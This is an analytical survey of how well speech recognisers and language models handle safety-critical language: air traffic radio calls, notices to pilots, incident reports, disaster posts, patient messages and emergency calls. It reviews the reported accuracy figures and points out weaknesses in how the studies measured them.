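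Apron controllers direct aircraft between their parking stands and the taxiways. *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues) tested whether software could take over typing the controllers' spoken instructions into a ground-traffic system. The tests used the training simulator at Frankfurt airport, where 14 controllers handled very heavy simulated traffic over five days in June 2022. The speech recogniser used a language model adapted to the airport's speech and a list of likely callsigns. A rule-based program then turned the recognised text into commands.

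| Test | WER | Callsigns recognised | Commands recognised | Commands wrong | Commands missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with recordings cut correctly | 3.1% | 97.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Live, during the trials | 5.0% | 95.2% | 88.7% | 4.3% | 7.5% |

The paper's summary gives the offline figures rather than the live ones, which reflect what the controllers experienced. During the live trials, the software had no access to the push-to-talk signal, so it had to detect from the audio when each transmission began and ended.

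At a WER of 3.1%, the formula reaches 91.8% only if fewer than three words in each command have to be correct. A four-word callsign such as "Lufthansa four nine nine" should be transcribed correctly 88% of the time, yet the system recognised 97.4% of callsigns. Flight data accounted for much of the difference, because they identified the aircraft at the airport and those a controller would soon need to address.

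Better speech recognition would probably not recover all the missing commands. Even with perfect transcripts of live traffic, software from the same research group recognised 98.5% of commands in Prague and 94.8% in Vienna, according to Helmke and colleagues.

The Frankfurt average also hides large differences between instructions. These are offline results for some of the common types:

| Instruction | Number | Recognised | Wrong | Missed |
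|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi via a named route | 2,922 | 86.9% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| Hold short of a point | 1,837 | 89.3% | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| Change frequency | 1,387 | 95.7% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Give way | 728 | 69.6% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| Push back from the stand | 663 | 92.3% | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Controllers phrase "give way" instructions in many ways, and the rules covered only some of them. The meaning can also depend on what the pilot sees. "Give way to the A320 from the right" is clear from the cockpit, but the software has to work out which A320 will reach which crossing.

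Almost all the failures on "hold short" were omissions. These are dangerous even though they seem safer than wrong commands, because a ground-traffic system with no record of the instruction can't warn anyone when the aircraft passes the point where it should have stopped.

#### From the command to the action

Software checks can stop a wrong command before it reaches the aircraft. The Frankfurt software dropped unlikely combinations, such as a left turn and a right turn in the same transmission. The ground-traffic system then rejected commands that didn't fit the traffic, such as one sending an arriving flight to a runway for take-off. It also ignored commands for aircraft that the speaker wasn't controlling.

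Such checks turn some wrong commands into missing ones. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech* reports that a commercial off-the-shelf recogniser extracted between 31% and 82% of commands, depending on the controller. Software that predicted which instructions were possible kept the command error rate between 4.8% and 6.6%. The controller with the worst recognition therefore saw few wrong commands but had to enter most commands by hand.

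In Frankfurt, controllers made 85% fewer manual inputs with speech recognition than without it, and their average workload rating fell from 9.7 to 7.5 on a 20-point scale. Inputs fell partly because controllers left some recognition errors uncorrected. They skipped these corrections because the person playing the pilot had heard the instruction, so the simulated aircraft usually pushed back even if the system missed the pushback. The people playing the pilots had to correct every error, and their inputs fell by 60%.

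Uncorrected errors can also enter the record by default. In *Understanding Tower Controller Communication for Support in Air Traffic Control Displays*, Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues describe a simulated control room for three Lithuanian airports. The display highlighted each recognised command, and the system accepted it after ten seconds unless the controller changed it. In live runs with this support, the software recognised 82.9% of all commands and 89.4% of those it could show on the display. Ohneiser and colleagues noticed a tendency to over-rely on the system when it was working well. In a separate trial with simulated Norwegian airports, controllers felt they had lost a chance to check themselves because they no longer entered their own clearances.

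Some controllers in the Lithuanian test said they kept closer to standard phraseology when they were using the system, and callsign recognition was about five points higher in those runs. Accuracy measured on ordinary recordings may therefore slightly understate how well the same system would work for people who know it is transcribing them.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

The command recognition rate counts a wrong gate and a wrong runway equally. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how dangerous mistakes were as well as how many there were. They took 1,000 radio calls, about 1.2 hours of speech, from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport in March 2025. A licensed controller and a commercial pilot helped review the calls.

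Each call was labelled with one of nine action types. Holding, taxiing and giving way counted as high-risk, changing frequency and pushing back as medium-risk, and the rest, such as greetings, as low-risk. Each type also had a set of critical slots. Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much it would matter if software missed or misunderstood each kind of information, and the researchers averaged their ratings to get weights.

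| Information | Weight | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | 1.00 | Gate | 0.40 |
| Runway | 0.95 | Report | 0.40 |
| Condition | 0.95 | Frequency | 0.30 |
| Taxiway | 0.90 | Controller's name | 0.25 |
| Vehicle | 0.65 | Greeting | 0.05 |
| Qualifier | 0.50 | | |

The score for call i is

$$\text{Score}_i=r(a_i)\,\frac{\sum_{s} w_s\,m_{i,s}}{\sum_{s} w_s}$$

The sums run over the critical slots s of action type aᵢ, w is a slot's weight, and m is 1 if the model gets the slot right and 0 otherwise. The factor r is 1 if the model identifies the action type correctly. If it doesn't, r is 0 for a high-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one. The risk score is the average over all 1,000 calls. A separate strict score is 1 for a call if the action type and every critical slot are right, and 0 otherwise.

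The risk score can be very lenient. For example, a CONTACT instruction tells a pilot to call another controller on a new frequency. Its slots are the callsign, the frequency and the controller's name, weighted 1.00, 0.30 and 0.25. If the model gets only the frequency wrong, a pilot who followed the output would call on the wrong frequency, but the risk score is still 1.25/1.55, or 0.81, compared with a strict score of 0.

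The weights separate dangerous errors from minor ones less than one might expect. A TAXI instruction has five critical slots, including the runway and the boundary where the aircraft must stop. Chang and colleagues list no weight for the boundary, but if it has the same 0.95 as a condition, an instruction with the wrong runway still scores 3.35/4.30, or 0.78. That is barely below the score for a wrong frequency, because the other four slots carry most of the weight. The final average also weights a greeting the same as an instruction to hold.

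#### Results on clean transcripts

Chang and colleagues gave 11 language models human-checked transcripts and a written description of the task, without training them on air traffic data. The table shows five of the models. The second column applies the slot weights but ignores mistakes in the action type.

| Model | Weighted slots only | Risk score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
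| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The best risk score was 0.69. GPT-5.1 had the best strict score, 0.42, which means it made at least one critical mistake in 58% of the calls. The Gemini models had slightly higher risk scores than GPT-5.1 but got far fewer instructions entirely right. A buyer who looked only at the risk score would choose a model that more often gets part of an instruction wrong.

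The strongest models were often more than 94% accurate on callsigns, controllers' names and frequencies. Runways were much harder, and some of the Qwen models got fewer than one in five right. The recordings contain only 68 runway mentions, so the exact accuracy rates for runways are uncertain.

Some of the failures look like disagreements about labels. GPT-4o mini scored 0.41 on telling pilots from controllers, where random guessing would score about 0.5. It had probably put most calls in the same category. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.88 to 0.68 once action types counted, possibly because it misinterpreted the instructions or applied labels such as INFORM and UNKNOWN differently from the annotators. A few worked examples in the prompt might have raised the scores a good deal. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

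#### Results on recognised speech

For the voice test, five off-the-shelf recognisers transcribed the recordings and GPT-4o mini extracted the instructions.

| Input to GPT-4o mini | Action type | Risk-weighted slots | Risk score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-checked transcript | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Whisper large | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Whisper medium | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
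| Whisper small | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Whisper turbo | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With Whisper's transcripts, the risk score fell from 0.45 to between 0.04 and 0.07, and no recogniser's transcripts led to a fully correct instruction. Chang and colleagues conclude that even small recognition errors can invalidate safety-critical instructions, and that tests on clean text greatly overestimate reliability in practice.

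The study shows a fall, but it doesn't show that small recognition errors caused it. Chang and colleagues don't report the recognisers' WER, and none of the recognisers was trained on air traffic speech. In tests by Chew and colleagues, off-the-shelf versions of Whisper had WERs of 79% and 108% on other aviation speech from Singapore. If the Changi transcripts were nearly as bad, they gave GPT-4o mini very little usable text.

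GPT-4o mini was also a weak choice for the test. Its strict score on perfect text was 0.16, less than half that of GPT-5.1, and a stronger model might have recovered more from damaged transcripts. The experiment tested an unadapted recogniser with a weak interpreter, and a developer building a system for a control tower would probably replace both.

The matching rule may explain much of the rest. A slot counts as correct only if more than 90% of its words match the reference, so a slot shorter than ten words must match completely. A callsign with the right digits therefore fails if Whisper writes "321" for "three two one" and nobody has normalised the text. Chang and colleagues describe their annotations as normalised but do not report normalising the models' answers.

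The results fit a formatting problem. With the Whisper transcripts, action types stayed almost as accurate as before, while nearly all the slots failed. In about a quarter of the calls, all low-risk, the only critical slots were a callsign and sometimes a controller's name. It would be surprising if Whisper had misheard every one of those callsigns across the 1,000 calls, but a consistent difference in how it writes numbers could make nearly all of them fail. Rescoring the same output after converting the numbers to a common format would show how many of the failures were real errors.

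#### A pipeline with adapted parts

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a similar chain of software. The system used a version of Whisper fine-tuned on air traffic speech, a language model restricted to a fixed output format, and tracking data to resolve callsigns. It compared what people said with what the aircraft did and looked for broken procedures, mainly faulty readbacks.

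The test covered the busiest hour of each of three days at Allegheny County Airport near Pittsburgh. Annotators who hadn't seen the system's output found 12 violations. With the best language model, Qwen3.8-27B, the system found 11 of them (92%), and 79% of its reports were correct, which implies about three false alarms. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, was 0.85.

When only the language model changed, the F1 score ranged from 0.36 to 0.85. More computation didn't reliably help. When Qwen3.8-27B generated intermediate reasoning before answering, it found only 58% of the violations, and its median time per call rose from 1.6 to 38 seconds, a delay that could make a warning useless to a controller.

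With only 12 violations, each one changes the detection rate by about eight points. A result of 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The score doesn't measure how many ordinary instructions the system interpreted correctly, so it isn't comparable with the Changi figures. It does show that an interpreter working from recognised speech need not score near zero when the recogniser suits the radio traffic and the software has data on which aircraft are present.

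### Language models that correct transcripts

A language model can also try to repair a transcript before the instruction is extracted. In the simplest version, the model receives the recogniser's text and a prompt to fix any mistakes. It has no access to the recording, so it has to identify likely errors from its knowledge of language.

*Exploring the Integration of Large Language Models into Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2023), an early study, tested several language models on transcripts of ordinary speech, and all of them raised the WER. More detailed instructions to GPT-3.5 made the increase smaller, but the WER was still no lower than that of the original transcripts.

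Ma, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?*, had more success by giving ChatGPT several of the recogniser's candidate transcripts instead of one. This improved the output of a transducer and of an encoder-decoder on several test sets. Differences between the candidates indicate which words are uncertain. If one candidate has "one one zero" and another "one zero zero", the middle digit is in doubt, but the other two are probably right.

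Ma and colleagues also tried a constrained version, in which ChatGPT could only choose one of the listed candidates. This stops it from writing a callsign that is not in any candidate, but it also limits the possible gain, because the right transcript may not be on the list. In *Generative Speech Recognition Error Correction with Large Language Models and Task-Activating Prompting* (2023), choosing the best candidate every time from the recogniser's lists for spoken questions about airline flights still gave a WER of 6.43%, the lowest that any method limited to those lists could reach.

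#### When a correction does harm

A language model is most likely to change text that looks unusual, and correct radio calls often look unusual. For example, it may take the first "two" in "climb two two thousand" for a misspelling of "to" and turn a climb to 22,000 feet into one to 2,000 feet. The changed version reads better, so a person checking the text would have less reason to question it.

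Correcting transcripts with a language model can lower overall accuracy even if the model repairs many mistakes. Suppose a recogniser gets 90 of 100 calls right. If the model repairs 3 of the 10 wrong calls but spoils 5 of the 90 right ones, only 88 are right afterwards. A more accurate recogniser leaves fewer mistakes to repair and more correct text to spoil.

Naderi, Hermann and colleagues therefore used the recogniser's confidence to decide which text to send for correction (*Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures*, 2024). In the same example, suppose the 20 least certain calls include eight of the ten wrong ones. Sending only those 20, with the same rates of repair and damage, would on average fix two or three calls and spoil fewer than one. Naderi and colleagues found that filtering could improve the results of less accurate recognisers.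 However, it does not catch errors the recogniser made with high confidence.

More recent work includes *RECOVER* (2026), which uses several versions of a transcript to correct names and other specific items. These studies mostly concern everyday speech, and a lower WER there doesn't show that a method is safe for flight levels. A better test would count how many correct callsigns, levels and runways the model changed, since an average can hide a few dangerous changes among many harmless repairs.

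In air traffic control, some developers limit the language model to a narrower task. ASTRA, a training simulator by Chew and colleagues, first searches the transcript for keywords such as "climb" to find the likely command types. A language model then fills in the values for those types only. The model therefore can't return a command type that the keywords don't support, but it can still enter the wrong level. Chew and colleagues tested the transcription, synthetic voices and grading of trainees, but not this extraction step.

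### Models that take speech directly

A recogniser followed by a language model usually passes on a single transcript and discards the alternatives. A speech-input model can go from the audio, X, to an instruction, Z, without settling on one wording first. Ideally, it would weigh every possible transcript Y:

$$P(Z\mid X)=\sum_{Y}P(Z\mid Y,X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose unclear audio leaves a 40% chance that the controller said "climb two two thousand", a 35% chance of "climb to two thousand" and a 25% chance of "climb two thousand". A pipeline that keeps only the most likely transcript produces an instruction to climb to 22,000 feet. But the other two transcripts both mean 2,000 feet, so there is a 60% chance that this was the instruction. A real speech-input model may not combine these probabilities so accurately, and a pipeline can get some of the same benefit by passing on several candidate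 transcripts.

The Changi study doesn't show whether a speech-input model is better than a recogniser feeding a language model, because it didn't test a speech-input model. Chang and colleagues call their voice test end-to-end, but it transcribed the speech first. The nearest evidence comes from noise tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which a single outdoor sound made Qwen3-Omni much worse at spoken arithmetic. But those tests used everyday recordings with artificial noise, and they didn't compare the model with a good recogniser feeding a good language model.

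A speech-input model could output a transcript alongside the instruction for people to check, but the two might not match. If the transcript contained "one one zero" and the instruction field contained flight level 100, the controller would have to ask the pilot which was right.

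## Language models reading written safety messages

A language model can misread a typed safety message. Notices to pilots contain many abbreviations that are rare in ordinary writing, and people who are ill or frightened make typing mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos.

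### How a model splits unfamiliar text

Developers usually build a model's list of tokens with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the two that occur side by side most often in a large body of text, and merges them into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. A common word such as "runway" ends up as one token, while the abbreviation "RWY" might stay split into "R" and "WY".

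Tokenisers can also split numbers awkwardly. In a notice to pilots, 2112090022 means 00:22 on 9 December 2021. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes would produce 211, 209, 002 and 2, splitting the month across two tokens.

A typo can change how a word is split into tokens. "Breathing" is usually one token, but "breahting" might become "bre", "aht" and "ing", fragments whose vectors the model learned mostly from other words. The model then has to use self-attention to infer the meaning from the surrounding text. This is easy in "I have trouble breahting" but harder in a short message with several mistakes. Capital letters and stray spaces also change the tokens, even though a human reader would barely notice them.

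Abbreviations can be harder than typos because several meanings may fit. In a medical note, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. If the model picks the wrong meaning, the rest of its answer will usually fit that meaning, because each new word depends on the words before it. The answer will read well whether or not the model interpreted the abbreviation correctly.

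### Notices to pilots

Authorities issue NOTAMs (Notices to Airmen, or Notices to Air Missions) to tell pilots about temporary hazards or changes, such as a closed runway. They issue more than a million a year, and one flight briefing can contain 80 to 120. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warns in its *notam reporting guidance* that the number and poor quality of these notices often obscure critical information.

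#### Translation into plain English

In *Semantics-Aware Prompting for Translating NOtices To AirMen*, Dani, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2025) had six language models translate 270 notices and compared the results with translations by pilots and air traffic experts. Models given the raw text had often misread airport names, abbreviations and times, so software expanded many of these first.

One notice for Savoonga Airport in Alaska read "AD AP ALL SFC WIP SN REMOVAL", followed by the start and end times. "WIP" means work in progress, so crews were clearing snow from all surfaces. One translation described the work as "complete", which might lead a pilot to expect a clear runway when a snowplough was still on it. Three other translations correctly described the snow removal as under way but left out that it affected all surfaces.

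Adding one worked example to the prompt helped, especially when software chose one similar to the notice. The researchers scored how well names, dates and similar items matched the human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, improved from 0.23 to 0.36, about the same as GPT-4's 0.37 without an example. With one, GPT-4 improved only to 0.39.

These scores are a poor guide to safety. The software that identified the names and dates could not classify runway names, taxiway names or coordinates, which are often critical slots. The other main scores measured word overlap or general similarity, so changing "in progress" to "complete" would lower a long translation's score very little.

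#### Extraction into fields

Flight-planning software needs separate fields, such as the runway and its status, more than a readable sentence. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 12,347 notices from around the world for *Knots*. Two flight dispatchers annotated each notice, and a third settled their disagreements. A field counted as correct only if its type and value both matched exactly.

The table gives F1 scores in per cent for two models, with no examples in the prompt and with five.

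| Type of notice | Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | Gemini 2.5 Flash, five | GPT-5 Nano, none | GPT-5 Nano, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aids | 95.8 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Ground facilities | 90.9 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Runways and taxiways | 80.5 | 84.2 | 79.2 | 82.9 |
| Flight hazards | 66.2 | 84.3 | 63.5 | 81.5 |
| Airspace | 68.5 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores for airspace and hazards to longer notices and more complicated instructions. Length can't be the whole explanation, because runway and taxiway notices were the longest on average and scored better than airspace notices.

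The scores also depend on rules the dispatchers chose. For example, if runway edge lights are partly out of service, the correct answer is "unavailable". The rule is cautious, but a model that accurately reported a partial failure would be marked wrong.

The same group used a stricter test in *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), counting a notice as correct only if every field was right. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 82.8% across four types of notice, and GPT-4o averaged 78.5%. At that accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 would get at least one field wrong in about 17 notices in a briefing of 100.

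Some mistakes are omissions, which a search for wrong words would miss. One notice declared Choiseul Bay Airport in the Solomon Islands "closed to all operations" without mentioning a runway. The correct output also lists runway 07R as closed, but systems without data on the airport's layout often leave it out. A program that checks only the runway field could then treat the runway as open.

In July 2026, the flight-planning company Jeppesen ForeFlight announced ClearNOTAMs, a feature that summarizes notices to pilots in plain language. The company says it will help pilots understand notices "faster and with greater confidence", according to AVBrief's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Adds AI-Decoded NOTAMs Feature*. AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* (2026) explains that the summary will be the main text, which pilots can expand to see the original. Automated checks will evaluate each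 translation first. If a mistake like the one at Savoonga passed those checks, only a pilot who opened the original could notice it.

### Incident reports

Pilots, controllers and mechanics write reports after incidents, and analysts sort them to find patterns. Misreading a report rarely endangers the flight it describes, but many such errors could hide a recurring fault.

The first language models adapted to this task were versions of BERT, a 2018 model that learns by predicting hidden words. *NASP-T* (2025) describes two of them. Developers trained SafeAeroBERT on more than 400,000 reports from NASA's voluntary reporting system and the US accident investigator, and Aviation-BERT on more than 500,000. SafeAeroBERT outperformed ordinary BERT on some classification tasks, particularly those involving reports about weather and procedures. Aviation-BERT was better than BERT at assigning several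 problem labels to one report, with a higher F1 score and a smaller share of wrong labels.

Those comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because they show that aviation text helped a model that had seen little of it, and a large model from 2026 has probably already trained on many public reports. Newer work instead tests prompts and retrieval, where software looks up relevant reference material and adds it to the prompt. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), for example, applies both to a small general model.

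*Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of language models that retrieval addresses. They lack information about safety directives issued after their training ended, and they can't reliably show an engineer where a recommendation came from. A retrieved document can supply both the missing information and a source, though the model may still misinterpret the document.

### Messages sent during disasters

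After an earthquake or flood, relief workers may have to find a few urgent reports among thousands of social media posts. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) describes how the software for classifying these posts has changed. Early classifiers represented each word by a fixed vector. Developers then fine-tuned BERT models, including CrisisBERT for disasters, and more recently fine-tuned large language models that can give one post several labels.

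*Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026) gives models the same instructions that human labellers received and asks for one category per tweet. One example tweet reports that the Red Cross will transfer $50 million to evacuees from a wildfire in Fort McMurray, Canada. A model could plausibly file it under donations or displaced people, so some errors in this task are disagreements about which category fits.

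*A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026) tests models on labeling messages by the kind of humanitarian information and the kind of disaster. Its measures include macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The calculation covers only valid outputs, so an urgent message that gets an unusable answer is left out of the score instead of counting as a failure.

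#### From one disaster to the next

A classifier trained on one disaster may rely on its place names and hashtags, which are useless in the next. A random split between training and test tweets hides this problem, because both parts come from the same event and may contain copies of the same post. It is better to train the classifier on some disasters and test it on a different one.

Even a classifier that reads every message equally well in both places can become much less useful. In a hypothetical earthquake, 30% of messages report trapped people. The classifier flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The share of its alerts that are correct is

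$$\frac{0.30\times0.90}{0.30\times0.90+0.70\times0.05}\approx 89\%$$

If only 3% of messages in a later flood report trapped people, the share falls to

$$\frac{0.03\times0.90}{0.03\times0.90+0.97\times0.05}\approx 36\%$$

Nearly two-thirds of the alerts are now false because of label shift. The relief team would have to change the alert threshold or accept many more false alarms.

A general language model needs no disaster-specific training, so it avoids learning one event's hashtags. But the Fort McMurray fire happened in 2016, and news about it is probably in the training data of many current models. A good score on tweets about that fire may therefore overstate how well the model would do in a new one. Messages written after the model's training ended would be a fairer test.

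### Patients' messages

Patients increasingly describe their symptoms to chatbots, and some clinics use language models to help answer messages. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a patient writes affects the advice. The main test used 61 questions about cancer care and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It excluded cases in which gender mattered medically.

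The researchers made nine versions of each message. Simple rules added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed all the letters to upper or lower case. A small language model rewrote other versions to sound uncertain or more colourful, or to change or remove the patient's gender. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or using a resource such as a laboratory test.

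The table shows how much more often the advice changed than in the baseline, in percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of messages.

| Change to the message | Managing at home | Seeing a clinician | Tests and other resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
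| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The typo result is the most convincing evidence that surface form matters, because typos barely changed average message length. Colourful rewrites made messages 10 to 15% longer, so they may have added or altered medically relevant details.

A change in advice isn't always for the worse. Extra spaces made the models 3.6 percentage points more likely to reduce care by advising patients to manage at home. Typos raised that likelihood by 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

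#### Comparing models with doctors

Doctors may also react to a patient's tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared how people and models respond to such changes, and *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on a larger scale, with 7,356 judgments from ten doctors and about 226,000 model responses. For each original case, the majority view of three doctors served as the correct answer.

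On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original messages but was the steadiest, never losing more than 3.6 points.

The rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The paper reports a 14.2-point loss for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but its figures for the three decisions average 10.9, so one of them is probably a misprint. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but this is weak evidence that their judgment is steady, because the researchers had selected cases where the majority advice didn't change.

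The two studies found errors in opposite directions. The 2025 paper found that altering messages tended to reduce the care that models recommended, while the 2026 paper found that most models recommended unnecessary care, often more so after a message was altered. Different models, cases and reference answers could explain the difference. A clinic therefore can't correct these errors by making every recommendation slightly more cautious.

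### Training, glossaries and prompts

The experiments on pilots' notices allow the most direct comparison of remedies. The first two rows of the table show F1 scores, and the others show the share of notices with every field correct.

| Remedy | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, flight hazards | 66.2% | 84.3% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Qwen3-8B, runways and taxiways | 82.4% | 81.0% |
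| Ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B, all four tasks | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Distilled DeepSeek 7B, all four tasks | 45.8% | 21.2% |
| Retrieval of airport data | NOTAM-Evolve, all four tasks | 74.0% | 76.2% |

Adding examples to the prompt is the easiest remedy and often helped a good deal. In *Knots*, Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower on runways with examples, although the paper describes them as better in every condition. Asking a model to reason step by step helped less consistently, raising Gemini's score on hazards to only 72.8% and lowering Qwen3-8B's on runways to 78.6%.

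Further training produced both the largest gain and the worst failure. Ordinary fine-tuning more than halved the score of the distilled DeepSeek model, a small model designed to reason before answering. In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu and colleagues suggest that training it on answers without reasoning damaged its ability to reason. Formatting may also have contributed, since answers in the wrong format counted as wrong.

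Their own method raised the same model's score from 45.8% to 72.1% by repeatedly training it on its correct answers and on comparisons between correct and incorrect ones. Rewriting each notice five ways and taking the most common answer raised the score to 76.2%. This final score may be slightly too high, because training stops when accuracy on the test set reaches a target.

Retrieval added only 2.2 points on average, but it supplies facts that are not in the message, such as which runway belongs to a closed airport. A glossary similarly supplies the meanings of abbreviations. In an example from Dani and colleagues, a translation made without decoding rules omitted a 50-foot-wide strip of de-icing liquid on the taxiways at Spokane, but the translation included it when the rules were in the prompt.

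But glossaries have gaps. In another notice, the software expanded "PJE" to "parachute jumping exercise" but left "SFC", meaning surface, unexpanded. Dani and colleagues also used a tokeniser that keeps whole words and abbreviations together, though only in the small model that chose the examples. That tokeniser suits American notices, which must use prescribed terms such as "clsd" for closed. It would work less well on the *Knots* notices, which come mostly from Europe and Asia and vary more in wording, and it would handle patients' misspellings poorly.

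*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) says that language models handle typos better than earlier software, but still recommends careful prompts and added medical knowledge. When the model looks up that knowledge, a misspelled question may retrieve the wrong passage, and the model can then write a well-supported answer to a question the patient didn't ask.

*Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* checks separately whether the retrieved passage is relevant and whether the answer is appropriate. It uses 80 Turkish questions, 20 each with abbreviations, misspellings, everyday expressions and mixed Turkish and English. Twenty questions of each type are too few to establish safety, because even if the model answered all 20 misspelled questions well, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as 14%.

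Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. The typo experiment used GPT-4 and other models of that generation. The newest models tested on notices, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2, date from 2025. *Sense and Sensitivity* tested newer models on tone and gender but did not repeat the typos or extra spaces. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to test them. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested models on a related task, sorting artificial radio transcripts into normal, warning and hazard, and found GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 no better than GPT-4o.

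## Emergency calls and clinical speech

People calling an ambulance may have to describe symptoms while crying, shouting across a room or whispering so that an intruder doesn't hear them. The vocal folds don't vibrate during a whisper, so the voice loses its pitch and much of the energy in its vowels, and the faint hiss that remains is easily lost on a phone line. Speech recognisers also make more errors on unfamiliar accents, even in good recordings.

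Real emergency calls contain medical details and home addresses, so emergency services rarely share them with researchers. Researchers have therefore published far fewer error rates for emergency calls than for air traffic control.

### Transcribing the call

Jin, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*, compared 12 speech recognisers while developing TeleEMS, a system that would let ambulance crews see and hear a patient before arriving. They had no suitable collection of real conversations, so they wrote 40 conversations between a caller and a medic, each containing two symptoms taken from American ambulance records. Four volunteers each read all 40 aloud, and the researchers recorded them with a phone, smart glasses and a professional microphone, making 480 recordings.

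Whisper small and Whisper medium had the lowest WERs, ahead of three Google services, one of them designed for medical conversations. But overall WER was a poor guide to how accurately symptoms were transcribed. Some recognisers, including Google's medical one, had a much lower error rate on symptom words than on the rest of the conversation. In other cases, symptoms were transcribed badly even though the overall WER was low.

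In one example, Google's standard service transcribed all the ordinary words correctly but wrote "shown up of breath" for "shortness of breath" and "arts" for "ards". In a 60-word conversation, these three word errors would give a WER of 5%, even though both symptoms were transcribed incorrectly.

"Ards" stands for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a diagnosis that a frightened relative would be unlikely to give. The scripts used clinicians' words because the symptoms came from ambulance records, so their vocabulary was probably harder than that of a real call. The test was otherwise easier, because the volunteers were calm, read from a script and were not on a telephone line.

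Jin and colleagues also trained a language model, EMSLlama, to find the symptoms in a faulty transcript and write them in standard form. Its output exactly matched the correct symptoms 89% of the time on Whisper medium's transcripts, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. The comparison favours EMSLlama because its training examples included garbled symptoms from recordings of the same 40 conversations used in the test, along with the right answers to many of the mistakes it had to correct.

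Its advantage nearly disappeared when another model used the symptoms to choose a treatment protocol, the standard set of steps for a condition.

| Information given to the model | Correct protocol ranked first | Correct protocol in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, perfect transcript | 60% | 76% |
| Whole conversation, Whisper medium | 61% | 73% |
| Symptoms extracted by GPT-4o from Whisper medium | 68% | 88% |
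| Symptoms extracted by EMSLlama from Whisper medium | 66% | 89% |
| Correct symptoms, supplied by people | 67% | 90% |

The symptoms GPT-4o identified were nearly as useful as the correct ones, so many of the differences counted as errors were probably harmless variations in wording. Replacing Whisper's transcript with a perfect one also made little difference. The protocol model was the larger source of error, because its first choice was wrong a third of the time even with the correct symptoms. The test had only 42 cases, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

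### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

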